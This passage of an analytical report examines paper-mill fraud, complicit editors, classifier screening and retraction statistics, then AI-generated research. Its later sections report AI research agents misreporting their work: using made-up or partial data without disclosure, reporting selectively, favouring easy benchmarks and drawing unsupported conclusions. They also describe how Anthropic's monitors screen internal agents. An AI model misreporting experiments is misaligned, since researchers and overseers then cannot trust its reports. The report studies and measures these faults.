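The team then divided the groups into tighter clusters and compared publication dates and publishers. In nearly every cluster, the articles had appeared at about the same time and with the same few publishers. If unconnected authors had each stolen an image from the literature, the copies should be scattered across dates and publishers. Richardson and colleagues conclude that mills draw on a fixed bank of images for each batch and can place the whole batch at once. Part of this pattern could come from how people search, since a reader who finds one bad paper in a journal may well check those published alongside it. That would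 exaggerate the clustering, but it wouldn't explain why so many articles share images.

Journals had retracted 34.1% of the 2,213 articles. Some articles in the network may not deserve retraction, because when two articles share an image, one may be the legitimate original, but it's very unlikely that originals make up the other two-thirds.

### When the editor is part of the problem

*PLOS ONE* names the editor who handled each paper, so Richardson and colleagues could check whether some editors had accepted an unusual number of bad ones. They worked out how many later-retracted papers each of 18,329 editors would have accepted by chance, given the journal's retraction rate in each year. They flagged editors who had accepted significantly more, after correcting for the thousands of tests. They did the same for papers with PubPeer comments, and looked for authors whose papers went to flagged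 editors suspiciously often. They flagged 45 people who had served as editors, or 0.25% of all editors, who had handled 1.3% of the journal's articles but 30.2% of its retracted ones.

| | 45 flagged editors | All other editors |
|---|---|---|
| Articles accepted | about 3,600 | about 273,400 |
| Later retracted | about 212 | about 490 |
| Share retracted | 5.9% | 0.18% |

The contrast partly results from how the team selected the editors, because it flagged 22 of the 45 for accepting unusually many papers that were later retracted. The statistical test makes luck an unlikely explanation, but some editors may work in fields with more fraud. Richardson and colleagues had enough data to check this only for cell biology, where the result held.

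The journal may also have retracted some papers because of who had handled them. One group of flagged editors, active from 2020 to 2023 and based in four countries, sent most of their own submissions to one another. The journal has retracted more than half of the papers they accepted, with almost identical notices about authorship, competing interests and peer review. Those retractions are good evidence that the journal no longer trusted the process, but weaker evidence that each paper was fabricated. Still, 25 of the 45 flagged editors had also written papers that *PLOS ONE* retracted. The pattern isn't unique to *PLOS ONE*, since the same test flagged 53 editors for retractions at ten journals from the publisher Hindawi.

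An editor chooses the reviewers and can overrule them. Suppose that a share e of fabricated manuscripts goes to editors who accept them regardless, and that reviewers stop a share s of the rest. The share that gets published is

e + (1 − e)(1 − s).

Suppose cooperative editors accept 20% of fabricated manuscripts regardless of review. If reviewers stop 30% of the rest, 76% of all fabricated manuscripts still get through. If they stop 90%, 28% get through, and even with perfect reviewers 20% do. The share accepted by cooperative editors could also rise as reviewers improve, since paper mills would have more reason to seek those editors out. Mills' agents have reportedly tried to bribe editors.

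The reviews themselves may be fake. RetractBASE's *2025 insights*, a report from an open database of retractions, lists fake peer review as the most common reason for retraction, at 16.6% of records, compared with 10.9% for manipulated data and images. Better training for reviewers can't help with a manuscript that no independent reviewer has read.

Some businesses sell publication directly. The Academic Research and Development Association (ARDA), an Indian company, lists journals where it guarantees clients publication. Its list grew from 14 journals in January 2018 to 86 in March 2024. Richardson and colleagues found an article about roasting hazelnuts in a journal on HIV/AIDS care, a mismatch that a reviewer would need no forensic skill to question.

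Indexes such as Scopus, which many universities rely on when they credit publications, can delist suspect journals. Of the 39 Scopus-indexed journals that ARDA listed in 2020, Scopus later dropped 13, or 33%, compared with 0.5% of all active journals in Scopus. Delisting is a severe penalty for a journal but a minor one for ARDA, which responded to the loss of one group of journals by taking them off its website in May 2021 and advertising others.

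### Suspected papers multiply faster than retractions

Richardson and colleagues estimated how quickly the yearly number of each kind of article has been growing.

| | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Suspected paper-mill articles | 1.5 years |
| Retracted articles | 3.3 years |
| Articles with PubPeer comments | 3.6 years |
| All articles | 15.0 years |

After t years at these rates, the number of suspected mill articles has grown by a factor of 2^(t/1.5) and the number of retracted articles by 2^(t/3.3). The ratio between them has therefore grown by

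2^(t/1.5) ÷ 2^(t/3.3) = 2^(t/2.75).

The ratio of suspected paper mill articles to retracted ones doubles about every 2.75 years. At that rate, it would be 16 times as high after 11 years.

These rates describe recent years and can't continue for long. If they did, the suspected share of all articles would double every 1.7 years, and a field that started at 1% would reach 100% in about 11 years.

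The growth may also be partly an illusion. Richardson and colleagues caution that detection efforts have changed over time, and that organised fraud may always have been common but gone unnoticed. If experts search recent papers harder than old ones, their lists will show growth even where there is none. The team also notes that most experts believe the vast majority of mill papers remain undetected, so the lists may be too short in every year.

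### A classifier that reads titles and abstracts

Applying the same test to every year's papers avoids the problem of changing effort. Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, did this for 2,647,471 cancer papers published from 1999 to 2024. They suspected that mills write from templates, changing only the gene or the disease, and that the templates would leave traces in titles and abstracts. They trained BERT, a language model that can learn to sort text into categories, on sentences from retracted mill papers and from presumably genuine ones. The model scores each sentence in a new paper's title and abstract, then flags the paper or not based on the average score.

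The model flagged 261,245 papers, or 9.87%. To estimate how many of these flags are wrong, the team tested the model on papers excluded from its training data. One test used 276 mill papers from the Retraction Watch database, and the other used 3,094 suspected mill papers in which independent experts had found manipulated images. Each test also included a similar number of presumably genuine papers.

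The flagged share f depends on the true share p of mill papers in the literature:

f = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p).

Solving this for p gives a rough estimate of the true share, and from that the share of flags that are false.

| | Retraction Watch test | Experts' test |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 87% | 87% |
| Specificity | 96% | 99% |
| Implied share of mill papers | 7% | 10% |
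| Implied share of flags that are false | 41% | 8% |

A difference of three or four percentage points in specificity changes the share of flags that are false fivefold. Scancar and colleagues estimate that share at around 30%, assuming that 10% of cancer papers come from mills. But under that assumption, a model with the specificity measured in the first test would flag more than 12% of papers, rather than the 9.87% it did flag.

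Results on older papers favour the higher specificity. The model flagged only about 1% of papers from the early 2000s, before anyone had reported a paper mill, so it can't have raised false alarms on 4% of them. However, those papers covered different topics and used different wording, so the model may raise more false alarms on recent ones.

The choice of genuine papers is a bigger worry. The team took them mainly from Nordic institutions, Taiwan and four prestigious journals to avoid including undetected mill papers. Papers from these sources may be easier to tell from mill papers than ordinary honest papers are. Few came from mainland China, so the rate at which the model wrongly flags honest Chinese papers is mostly unknown. Yet it flagged 36% of all Chinese cancer papers, and Chinese institutions account for 68% of the papers it flagged.

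The model's misses are weaker evidence than they seem that it does more than flag Chinese writing. Scancar and colleagues find some reassurance in them because 90% of the mill papers it failed to flag were Chinese. But Chinese papers made up 47% of the test papers, and probably nearly all of them were among the mill papers, which were half of the total. About nine in ten mill papers would then have been Chinese, so about nine in ten of the misses would be too, whatever the model had learned.

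Better support comes from 873 cancer papers in which earlier researchers had found wrong or unverifiable gene sequences or cell lines. The model flagged 72% of these papers without any information about the errors. Honest laboratories make such mistakes too, so the papers weren't necessarily from mills, but the result suggests that the model detects more than writing style.

A flag means that a paper's title and abstract resemble those of retracted mill papers. The paper may come from a mill, it may be honest work that a mill copied, or the model may be wrong. The model doesn't analyse figures, so it can flag a mill paper however convincing the images are, but it would probably miss a fabricated figure in an otherwise original paper. Three journals now use it to screen submissions. Their editors don't reject a manuscript on a flag alone, and they keep flags from authors so that mills can't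 adjust their templates. Lacsina (2026), in *AI flags 250,000 cancer studies as scientists warn of fake research surge*, reports that the tool recognised 91% of known mill papers, but it recognised 87%, and 91% was its overall accuracy in the first test.

The flagged share of cancer papers rose from around 1% in the early 2000s to more than 15% in the early 2020s, doubling about every five years. That is far slower than the doubling every 1.7 years implied by Richardson's lists. The two rates aren't fully comparable, because the classifier covers only cancer research. The real growth was also faster if most of the early flags were false. Still, the gap suggests that some of the growth in the lists comes from people looking harder.

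The number of flagged papers fell slightly after 2022. Publishers may have become better at stopping mills, PubMed may not yet have listed all the recent papers, or mills may have replaced their templates with AI-written text that the model doesn't detect.

### Real data, formulaic findings

Some mass-produced papers contain no invented data. The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) has measured the health and diet of Americans for decades, and anyone can download the results. *Papermills as another challenge to research integrity and trust in science* points out that using such a respected source gives a paper instant credibility. An author can pick one measurement and one disease, test for an association, and fill in a template.

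*Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries* (Suchak, Aliu and colleagues, 2025) found 341 papers of this kind in 147 journals. The number averaged four a year from 2014 to 2021, then rose to 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023, and 190 in 2024 up to 9 October.

The main problem is the number of possible tests. A recent round of the survey has more than 700 variables, which can form about 245,000 pairs. If none of these were truly related, about 12,000 pairs would still pass the usual significance threshold of p < 0.05. An author who reports one of these can describe the data and the calculation truthfully, and a reviewer who repeats the calculation will get the same answer.

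Suchak and colleagues showed what happens when the papers are taken together. They found 28 that each linked depression to a different factor, from vitamin C to blood cadmium, and applied a correction for multiple tests known as Benjamini–Yekutieli. It ranks the m results from the smallest p-value to the largest, and asks the result in place k to satisfy

p ≤ (k ÷ m) × 0.05 ÷ (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m).

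With 28 results, the 15th-ranked needs a p-value of about 0.007 or less to stay significant. Two papers, on muscle mass and on a waist index, tied for 14th and 15th place with p-values of 0.008, so both narrowly failed. In all, 15 of the 28 findings were no longer significant.

The other 13 survived correction, so it would be unfair to call all such findings worthless. Suchak and colleagues say that many of the associations are of scientific interest, and acknowledge that the right number of tests to correct for is debatable. Correcting for only 28 may be lenient, because it ignores associations that researchers tested but never published.

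Authors can also choose which years to analyse. Fourteen papers dealt with the same index of inflammation, and only four used all the years available. Two of the fourteen linked the index to diabetes, one with data from 2003 to 2018 and the other with data from 2017 to 2020, although the survey had suitable data from 1999 to 2020. A reviewer of either paper could have asked why it left years out, but could not have known about thousands of similar submissions elsewhere.

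The problem extends well beyond NHANES. *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity* (Spick, Onoja and colleagues, 2026) compared the number of papers on each of 36 health datasets with a forecast based on 2014 to 2022. Nine datasets stood out, with a combined 23,005 papers in 2025, three times as many as in 2022 and 11,577 more than forecast. Papers that mention genomics, used as a comparison, increased only 1.4-fold.

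Titles also became more alike. In papers based on CDC WONDER, a US public health database that includes death records, the share with "trends" in the title rose from 20% to 69% in three years. Another of the nine datasets collects voluntary reports of drug side effects. These reports can't show how common a side effect is or whether the drug caused it, so formulaic papers based on them could mislead patients and doctors.

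Spick and colleagues did not read the papers one by one. They could not tell paper mills from individuals who use AI to write quickly. Some of the growth may be legitimate, since the UK Biobank, for example, has released new data. The growth extends beyond the countries usually associated with paper mills. Most of the increase in papers based on TriNetX, a network of medical records, came from the United States.

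These papers are awkward for journals because they lack the usual evidence of fraud. They may contain no images to check for duplication, and their raw data are genuine and public. Byrne and Stender (2025) report in *More science friction for less science fiction* that such manuscripts have overwhelmed some journals. Several journals now reject certain kinds automatically. The *Journal of Global Health* instead asks authors to explain their use of open data under the rules in *Journal of Global Health’s Guidelines for Reporting Analyses of Big Data Repositories*. *Beyond “Epidemiological Alchemy” in the Era of Open Data and Generative AI* doubts that explanations will help much, because AI can write those too.

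### What a retraction count measures

A rising number of retractions could mean that fraud is increasing or that journals are dealing with more of it. In simple terms,

retractions = faulty papers × share that someone detects × share of those that journals retract.

If there are 1,000 faulty papers, readers detect 20% of them and journals retract 30% of the ones detected, there will be 60 retractions. If readers start using better software and detect 40%, there will be 120, with no change in fraud.

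Ivan Oransky, a co-founder of Retraction Watch, compares the rise in retractions to cancer screening, which makes a disease seem more common by finding more cases. He told Bradford in *Rising Retraction Rates* that the rise probably has more to do with the number of people looking than with worse behaviour, and called the increase a good thing. Even so, journals have retracted less than 1% of each year's biomedical papers, and Oransky thinks they should probably retract more.

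The largest jump in retractions came from one publisher's decision. Scancar and colleagues report that after buying Hindawi, Wiley retracted nearly 11,000 papers suspected of coming from paper mills and closed 19 journals over two years. Bradford's chart of retractions in health and life sciences peaks at almost 8,000 in 2023, when Hindawi withdrew thousands. The mills had sold those papers earlier, and many would still be treated as sound if Wiley had not acted.

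Recent totals are just as sensitive to a few decisions. RetractBASE counted 6,844 retraction notices in 2025, 18.5% fewer than in 2024. Two journals, *Heliyon* and *International Wound Journal*, issued about 1,100 of them, or 16%. *Heliyon* alone went from 24 notices to 612. The overall fall may not be real, since databases take time to add recent notices, and 2024 included several mass retractions. Springer Nature retracted 2,923 papers that year, according to Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2025).

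The Retraction Watch database held more than 55,000 records in February 2025 and more than 63,000 in January 2026, as Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) reports. The records include some corrections, expressions of concern and papers that journals later reinstated.

In *A do-or-die moment for the scientific enterprise*, Richardson (2025) reports that most retractions in 2023 came in batches of more than ten from the same journal on the same day. Richardson finds this hard to reconcile with publishers' frequent claim that they judge every suspicious article on its own merits. A publisher can act on a whole batch once it concludes that the papers share an origin, but until then each complaint is about a single paper.

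Retraction rates can still show where fraud is concentrated if researchers can account for differences in scrutiny. Richardson and colleagues compared six neighbouring fields of RNA biology, using published corrections as a rough measure of how closely people reread the papers. Correction rates were similar, between 1.5% and 2.5% in every field, but retraction rates ranged from about 0.1% for papers on the gene-editing tool CRISPR to peaks of about 4% for papers on certain RNAs that don't code for proteins. This suggests a real difference in fraud but doesn't prove it. Authors themselves request many corrections, so the correction rate may be a poor measure of how hard outsiders are searching for paper mills in each field.

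### Delay and the response to public comments

Retractions can take days or decades. The *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted its AI-altered picture after 11 days, while *Nature* took 18 years to retract the Alzheimer's paper. Another *Nature* paper received an expression of concern 27 years after it appeared (Retraction Watch, *Weekend reads*, 2025). Averages calculated from retracted papers understate the delay because they leave out papers that should be retracted but haven't been.

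Delay alone could explain why journals have retracted so few suspected mill papers. Suppose that they retract every one exactly L years after publication, and that the total number of such papers doubles every 1.5 years. At any moment, the retracted ones are those more than L years old, which make up a share of

2^(−L/1.5).

With a three-year delay, an observer would find only 25% of the papers retracted, even though journals would eventually retract them all.

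The image network suggests the real situation is worse. About 91% of its articles appeared in 2020 or earlier, so they had been in print for at least three years when Richardson and colleagues downloaded the retraction records in March 2024. Two-thirds of the network's articles had still not been retracted. Extrapolating from current trends, the team expects journals to eventually retract only about a quarter of suspected mill papers.

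Every article in that network also had a public comment on PubPeer about a duplicated image, so the journals could have known. Suchak and colleagues cite a study of PubPeer that found journals had issued no correction in most cases where commenters had identified a serious problem. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, published an account by researchers who had identified 712 problematic genetics papers, 97% of which remained uncorrected.

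These studies can't show whether comments help, because they didn't compare papers that received comments with equally faulty papers that did not. Some comments may be wrong, or too vague for an editor to act on. But a comment clearly doesn't guarantee a response. By contrast, when *Molecular and Cellular Biology* searched its own archive and asked authors for their data, it corrected or retracted 46 of the 59 papers with duplications.

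Publishers may also find far more suspect articles than they can deal with quickly. In summer 2025, Frontiers announced that it would retract 122 articles linked to an "unethical" network and said there were thousands more.

Some researchers doubt that retractions are worth the effort. Mark Hanson, an immunologist who studies publishing, told Bradford that scientists move on from bad papers anyway and that a visible warning from the editor would be enough. His view may hold in a small field where people know which results to distrust, but it is less convincing for papers that outsiders rely on. Lacsina mentions a July 2026 report in *Nature* that suspected mill papers on cancer attract significantly more citations than legitimate ones. Some of those citations may come from other mill papers, because mills also sell citations. Jennifer Byrne, who co-wrote the classifier study, closed a cancer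 laboratory in 2017 because fake papers had targeted the genes it had studied for two decades.

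## What goes wrong in AI-generated research, and who catches it?

AI research agents sometimes misreport their experiments, and reviewers who see only the paper can easily miss this. In *CodeScientist*, Jansen, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) sent 19 findings by an AI agent to outside reviewers, who approved 13. One of the researchers also read the code and logs, repeated the experiments with more data, and rejected seven of the 13.

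### How much research AI systems do

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude led or collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work but did none of it fully autonomously, according to Reuters's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (2026).

The estimate depends on Claude's own judgement. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July. Claude investigated how much of each kind of task AI had done, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation. The ratings could be too high or too low, for example if the records didn't show that a person had redone an agent's work.

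Outsiders can't easily check AI-generated research done inside a company. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a plan to give independent evaluators about as much access as the company's own risk-assessment teams. The evaluator METR has already examined how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but its readers can't check them against the redacted evidence, much like peer reviewers who don't have the raw data.

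People see little of what the agents do. Reuters reports that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. Software screens every action in advance and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts of finished work each week, and about 50 of those, or one in 2,000, go to a person, according to IT之家. These monitors look for dangerous actions, not bad science, and Anthropic's researchers presumably check results in other ways.

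### An AI-written paper that passed peer review

In 2025, peer reviewers gave passing scores to a paper written entirely by AI Scientist-v2, an AI agent from the Japanese company Sakana AI and several universities. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team gave the agent the theme of a workshop on negative results at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The agent proposed about 40 ideas. The team picked three, ran the agent on each several times, and submitted the best manuscript for each without editing it.

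The workshop received 43 submissions, including these three. Reviewers knew that some might be AI-generated, but not which. One of the three papers scored 6, 7 and 6, averaging 6.33 out of 10, which placed it in roughly the top 45% of submissions. The other two scored too low for acceptance. The team withdrew the successful paper, as agreed beforehand. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) acknowledges that the organisers could still have rejected the withdrawn paper in a final review, which never took place.

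The result is less impressive than it sounds because such workshops accept most submissions. Jodi Schneider, an information scientist, says in Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready* that a mediocre graduate student could also get one paper in three into a venue that accepts 70%. The team also chose its best manuscripts to submit, so the experiment doesn't show how often the agent's papers would pass. But one of these papers took only about 15 hours and $140 to produce, so someone could generate many and submit the best.

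The paper reported that a new training method failed to help a neural network handle unfamiliar combinations of familiar parts. When Yamada and colleagues examined the code, they found an overlap of about 57% between the training data and the test data, a fault called data leakage. A network that has already seen the test data can answer from memory, which was especially damaging here because the paper was about how well a network copes with new material.

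Other faults were visible in the paper itself. One caption misinterpreted a graph, and another figure contradicted the text by showing one model clearly outperforming a second. The agent also credited a well-known type of neural network to a 2016 textbook instead of its inventors' 1997 paper. AI Scientist-v2 has a built-in check in which a vision model compares figures with their captions and the surrounding text, but these faults got through.

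Two of the three reviewers allowed the team to publish their reviews, and neither review mentions any of these faults. The reviewers ask for a better explanation of the method and for tests on more tasks or other kinds of network. In the summary, one reviewer wrongly described the agent's method as acting on the network's hidden states. It acted on the input embeddings, an earlier stage of processing, and the team thought the paper's wording could mislead readers about this.

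### Experiments that did not match the paper

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two open-source agents, AI Scientist-v2 and Agent Laboratory, for four faults: convenient choices of benchmark, data leakage, misuse of metrics and selective reporting. They invented a task that the agents' language models could not have seen. The agents had to develop a method for sorting strings of coloured shapes into two groups by a hidden rule.

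To detect leakage, the team secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the correct answers in the test data. A method that had learned the rule perfectly would then disagree with the test answers 20% or 30% of the time, so its accuracy should be no higher than about

1 − share of answers flipped,

or 80% and 70%. A much higher score would mean that the agent had trained on the test data or used different data.

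In four of its 20 runs, AI Scientist-v2 reported accuracies between 97% and 100%. The team found that it had often used only part of the supplied data or generated new data, and that its papers did not always disclose this. They found no sign that it had trained on the test data. Agent Laboratory also used only part of the data or generated new data in two of its 20 runs, and disclosed this in neither paper. The log for one of those two runs lists faster training or prototyping as the reason for making up a dataset.

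If an agent uses data it generated but its paper reports the result as coming from a supplied benchmark, the paper describes an experiment that did not take place. This is much like a fabricated figure, even though the agent did run some code and get some numbers.

Jansen and colleagues found a similar case. CodeScientist reported that an agent did better in a virtual environment when it built a graph of facts about its surroundings and verified the graph before using it. The code built the graph, but the agent never used it. Both this agent and the one it was compared with picked their actions at random. Such faults are hard to find because only a line or two may be wrong, and CodeScientist's programs averaged 506 lines.

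### Selective reporting and unsupported conclusions

Selective reporting can be built into an agent's design. Both agents in the hidden-pitfalls study use a language model to compare several versions of an experiment and choose one to develop or report. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah gave this model five versions, ranked by their scores on the data used for training and tuning. At first, the versions with better training scores also had better test scores. The team then reversed the test scores, so the version with the best training scores had the worst test score. Test scores should not affect the choice, so a sound selection process would have kept choosing the same version.

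| Version chosen | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist-v2, original | AI Scientist-v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best training scores | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst training scores | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

After the reversal, AI Scientist-v2 chose the version with the worst training scores about half the time, having never chosen it before.

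Choosing by test score exaggerates results even when every version is equally good. If k versions all have a true accuracy p, and the agent tests each on n examples, the best score will on average be about

p + c × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n),

where c is the expected maximum of k random draws from a standard normal distribution. With a true accuracy of 70% and 1,000 test examples, the best of five versions would score about 1.7 percentage points too high, and the best of 100 about 3.6 points too high. This assumes that the versions' scores vary independently, so the exaggeration would be smaller for versions that make similar mistakes. The reader of the final paper sees one score and can't correct for the others.

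CodeScientist also drew conclusions that its data did not support. In three papers, a modified agent appeared to beat a standard one, but the advantage disappeared when the researchers repeated the test with more data. In another paper, CodeScientist concluded that environments built from templates were as good as those built by hand. It had written both kinds into its own code, so the comparison could only have produced that result.

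### Error or deception?

The Office of Research Integrity excludes honest error from its definitions of fabrication and falsification. To check for this, an investigator can ask a human author what happened and look for a motive. If the author is an AI agent, researchers can instead rerun the study many times, changing one condition to see whether the agent slants its report towards flattering results.

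Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah did this with two equally valid measures of accuracy. One gave extra weight to strings with many different shapes, the other to strings with many different colours. They altered the test data to lower one score or the other, then recorded which measures each agent reported. An agent that chose measures to make its results look better would report only the higher score.

When the instructions listed the shape measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten where the shape score was lower. This looks like carelessness about instructions, not an attempt to mislead. When the colour measure came first, Agent Laboratory usually reported both. It left out the colour score in three of the ten runs where that score was lower, and in none of the ten where the shape score was lower. A gap that large would arise by chance about one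 time in five, so it is weak evidence of opportunism.

The findings on benchmark choice were also mixed. Agent Laboratory mostly took the first four on the list, whatever their difficulty. AI Scientist-v2 chose from the easiest group 47% of the time when it could see the best previous score for each benchmark, but only 18% of the time when it couldn't. New methods tend to score higher on easy benchmarks, so this preference would make the agent's method look better, whether or not that was the reason for it.

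The team found no deliberate misuse of metrics. This is reassuring about the agents' motives, but the study covered only two agents from 2025, and unintended faults mislead readers just as much. A check for signs of dishonesty would miss most of the faults the team found.

### What code and logs reveal

The three outside reviewers of CodeScientist's 19 findings were active researchers in the field. They rejected six findings, usually for reasons visible in the paper, such as comparison with a far too weak baseline. All three approved eight findings as sound and new, but four of those eight failed when Jansen and colleagues examined the code and repeated the experiments.

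The seven findings that passed the outside reviewers failed the closer check for different reasons. Three did not hold up with more data, and detecting the fault in the one about the unused graph required reading the code. The other three involved an overly simple test, a weak baseline and a partly hard-coded agent, and at least some of these problems could have been visible in the paper. One person, who had helped build the system, made the final judgement, and nobody measured how many faults that person missed or wrongly alleged.

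Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah measured the value of code and logs more directly. For each of the four faults they studied, they assembled 200 AI-generated research projects, half of which had the fault. They asked an AI model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to judge each project twice, once from the paper alone and once with the logs and code as well. Both times, they told it how to recognise the fault.

| Fault | Correct from the paper alone | Correct with logs and code |
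|---|---|---|
| Convenient choice of benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misuse of metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selective reporting | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

Given only the paper, the model did about as well as guessing. With logs and code, its sensitivity rose from 47% to 78% and its specificity from 56% to 70%.

The biggest improvements were for leakage and misuse of metrics, which the team had planted because they seldom or never occurred naturally. To create leakage, the team changed the code and logs, but it does not mention changing the paper. The paper may therefore have contained no sign of the leakage for anyone to find. This is realistic, because an agent that mixes up its data by accident won't report it, but it makes a poor result from the paper alone almost inevitable. For the other two faults, the improvement was about 16 percentage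 points.

Even with everything available, the model wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. If one project in ten had a given fault, only about 22% of the model's flags would be correct. With only the paper, about 11% would be correct, barely better than picking projects at random. Newer models would probably do better on both tasks. A more lasting limitation is that the study's logs were complete and, apart from the planted faults, accurate. The team warns that its methods may not catch misuse that never appears in the logs.

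### References to papers that do not exist

Language models sometimes invent references, with plausible titles and the names of real researchers. Reviewers let these references through even though anyone can search for the cited paper, which is much easier than checking an experiment.

GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software, scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, another leading machine-learning conference. Its staff confirmed 100 invented references in 53 papers, or 1.1% of those scanned. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) notes that three to five experts had reviewed each paper. The 53 papers had therefore received at least 159 reviews. Like the surveys of duplicated images, this count covers only accepted papers, so it can't show how many invented references reviewers stopped.

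Invented references have also increased quickly at other conferences. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, checked all papers from 2024 and 2025 at three conferences on language technology and found nearly 300 with at least one invented reference. Half of these papers came from the most recent conference, EMNLP 2025. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports three invented references in the 2025 proceedings of SIGCSE TS, a conference on computing education, and 17 in the 2026 proceedings. The 17 were in only seven publications, so a few careless authors could have produced much of the increase.

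A much larger audit covered 2,471,758 open-access biomedical papers with more than 125 million references. Its leader, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, told the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily in June 2026 that invented references had risen from about four per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 per 10,000 in early 2026. In the worst case, 18 of the 30 references the team checked in a cancer journal paper did not exist. Journals had neither corrected nor retracted 98.4% of the affected papers, although many were recent and editors may not have known about the problem.

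Topaz gave the system's accuracy as 91%. That figure probably applies to a smaller set of references, such as the ones the system flagged. It can't apply to all references, because misjudging 9% of them would mean about 11 million errors, far more than the number of invented references the system found.

An invented reference shows only that neither the authors nor the reviewers made sure the cited work existed. It doesn't prove that the paper's results are wrong or that the author meant to deceive. Topaz started the audit after an AI tool added an invented reference to a commentary Topaz was writing. Topaz knew that such tools invent references and had checked all those in the commentary, but missed this one until a journal editor questioned it.

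Automatic checks produce many false alarms, because a search can fail to find a real paper. *Testing Our Foundations* started with 464 suspicious references and confirmed only 30 as invented, or about 6%, though it counted only clear cases. *sciwrite-lint* (2026) describes a program that caught 67 of 68 planted faults, such as citations with no matching entry in the reference list, and raised no false alarms. On real papers, where the program also looked up references in databases and made other checks, it produced an average of 65 findings per paper. An AI model reviewed 379 of the most important findings and judged 14% correct, 60% false and the rest uncertain. Most of the false ones came from PDFs whose references lacked the standard identification codes that make a paper easy to look up.

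### AI systems as reviewers

AI systems have become much better at finding errors in papers, but most tests measure only their sensitivity (recall), not their positive predictive value (precision).

In SPOT, an early benchmark from 2025, no model initially found more than 21.1% of the known errors in a set of real manuscripts. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) used 26 of SPOT's mathematics and computer science papers, which contained 29 faulty equations or proofs. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found more than half of these errors in a single pass. Comparing this result with 21.1% probably overstates the progress, since the earlier score seems to cover all of SPOT's fields and types of error. The papers had also been retracted, so a newer model might have read about their errors during training.

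Researchers have avoided that problem by planting new errors in papers. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) tested several systems this way, including two called OpenAIReview and coarse. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted 45 errors about cited work in astrophysics papers and 45 in machine-learning papers. The errors included changed numbers and well-known methods credited to the wrong paper.

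| Errors | System | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| Real errors, SPOT | Best model in 2025 | 21.1% |
| Real errors in equations and proofs, part of SPOT | Gemini 3.1 Pro | More than 50% |
| Planted errors in mathematical symbols | OpenAIReview | 47.3% |
| Planted errors in experiments | coarse | 26.3% |
| Planted errors in claims | coarse | 19.6% |
| Planted citation errors, astrophysics | SKEPTHICAL | 46.7% |
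| Planted citation errors, astrophysics | Best other system | 26.7% |

The *BMJ*'s reviewers found between 29% and 33% of the planted errors in clinical trials, but the errors and papers differed too much for these numbers to show whether people or AI systems are better. Some AI reviewers also list only the five to ten problems they rank highest, so counting the errors they report may miss minor ones they noticed.

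The citation test shows how much access to sources can matter. SKEPTHICAL retrieves and reads the cited papers. Three of the systems it was compared with were language models that had only the manuscript and their training. Those three found 16.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics but 47.4% of those in machine learning. About a quarter of this gap arose because more of the machine-learning errors were obvious to anyone who knew the field. When *Auditing AI peer reviewers* adjusted for this, the machine-learning rate fell to 39.6%. The models' training probably also covered the machine-learning literature better. In a field that its training covers less well, a system that can't open the cited papers may miss most citation errors.

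Precision is harder to measure. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) planted 100 errors in ten papers and found that AI reviewers also raised illogical or imaginary problems. But a complaint about something other than a planted error may still be right, because the original paper may have had errors too. If a system finds five planted errors and lists 15 other problems, its precision could be anywhere from 25% to 100%, depending on how many of the 15 are real. Only experts checking each complaint can determine that. Planted errors may also differ from the ones authors make, so a system's recall on real papers could be higher or lower.

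*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) asked 45 scientists to judge human and AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals. Several praised the AI reviewers for comparing the paper with its code. One AI reviewer noticed that a program might not detect a pattern in the data the way the paper described, and another caught a problem that the human reviewers had missed. One scientist thought that nobody could have found a fault the AI reported from the manuscript alone, but added "if true". These comments suggest that AI reviewers will open files that human reviewers usually leave unread, but they don't show how often the AI reviewers were right.

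## Which findings carry over to research done by AI?

Applying peer review's record to AI research depends on four premises:

1. Reviewers see the report of a study but not how the authors produced it.
2. Authors can make a report plausible without making it true.
3. Faults are rare and reviewers have little time.
4. Correction comes late.

If all four premises were true of AI research agents, supervisors who read only the agents' papers would approve many faulty ones. The premise about plausibility carries over best, and may be even truer of AI. Faults in AI-generated research don't seem rare so far. The way supervisors organise the work largely determines how much they see and how soon they correct mistakes.

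### Supervisors can see more than reviewers do

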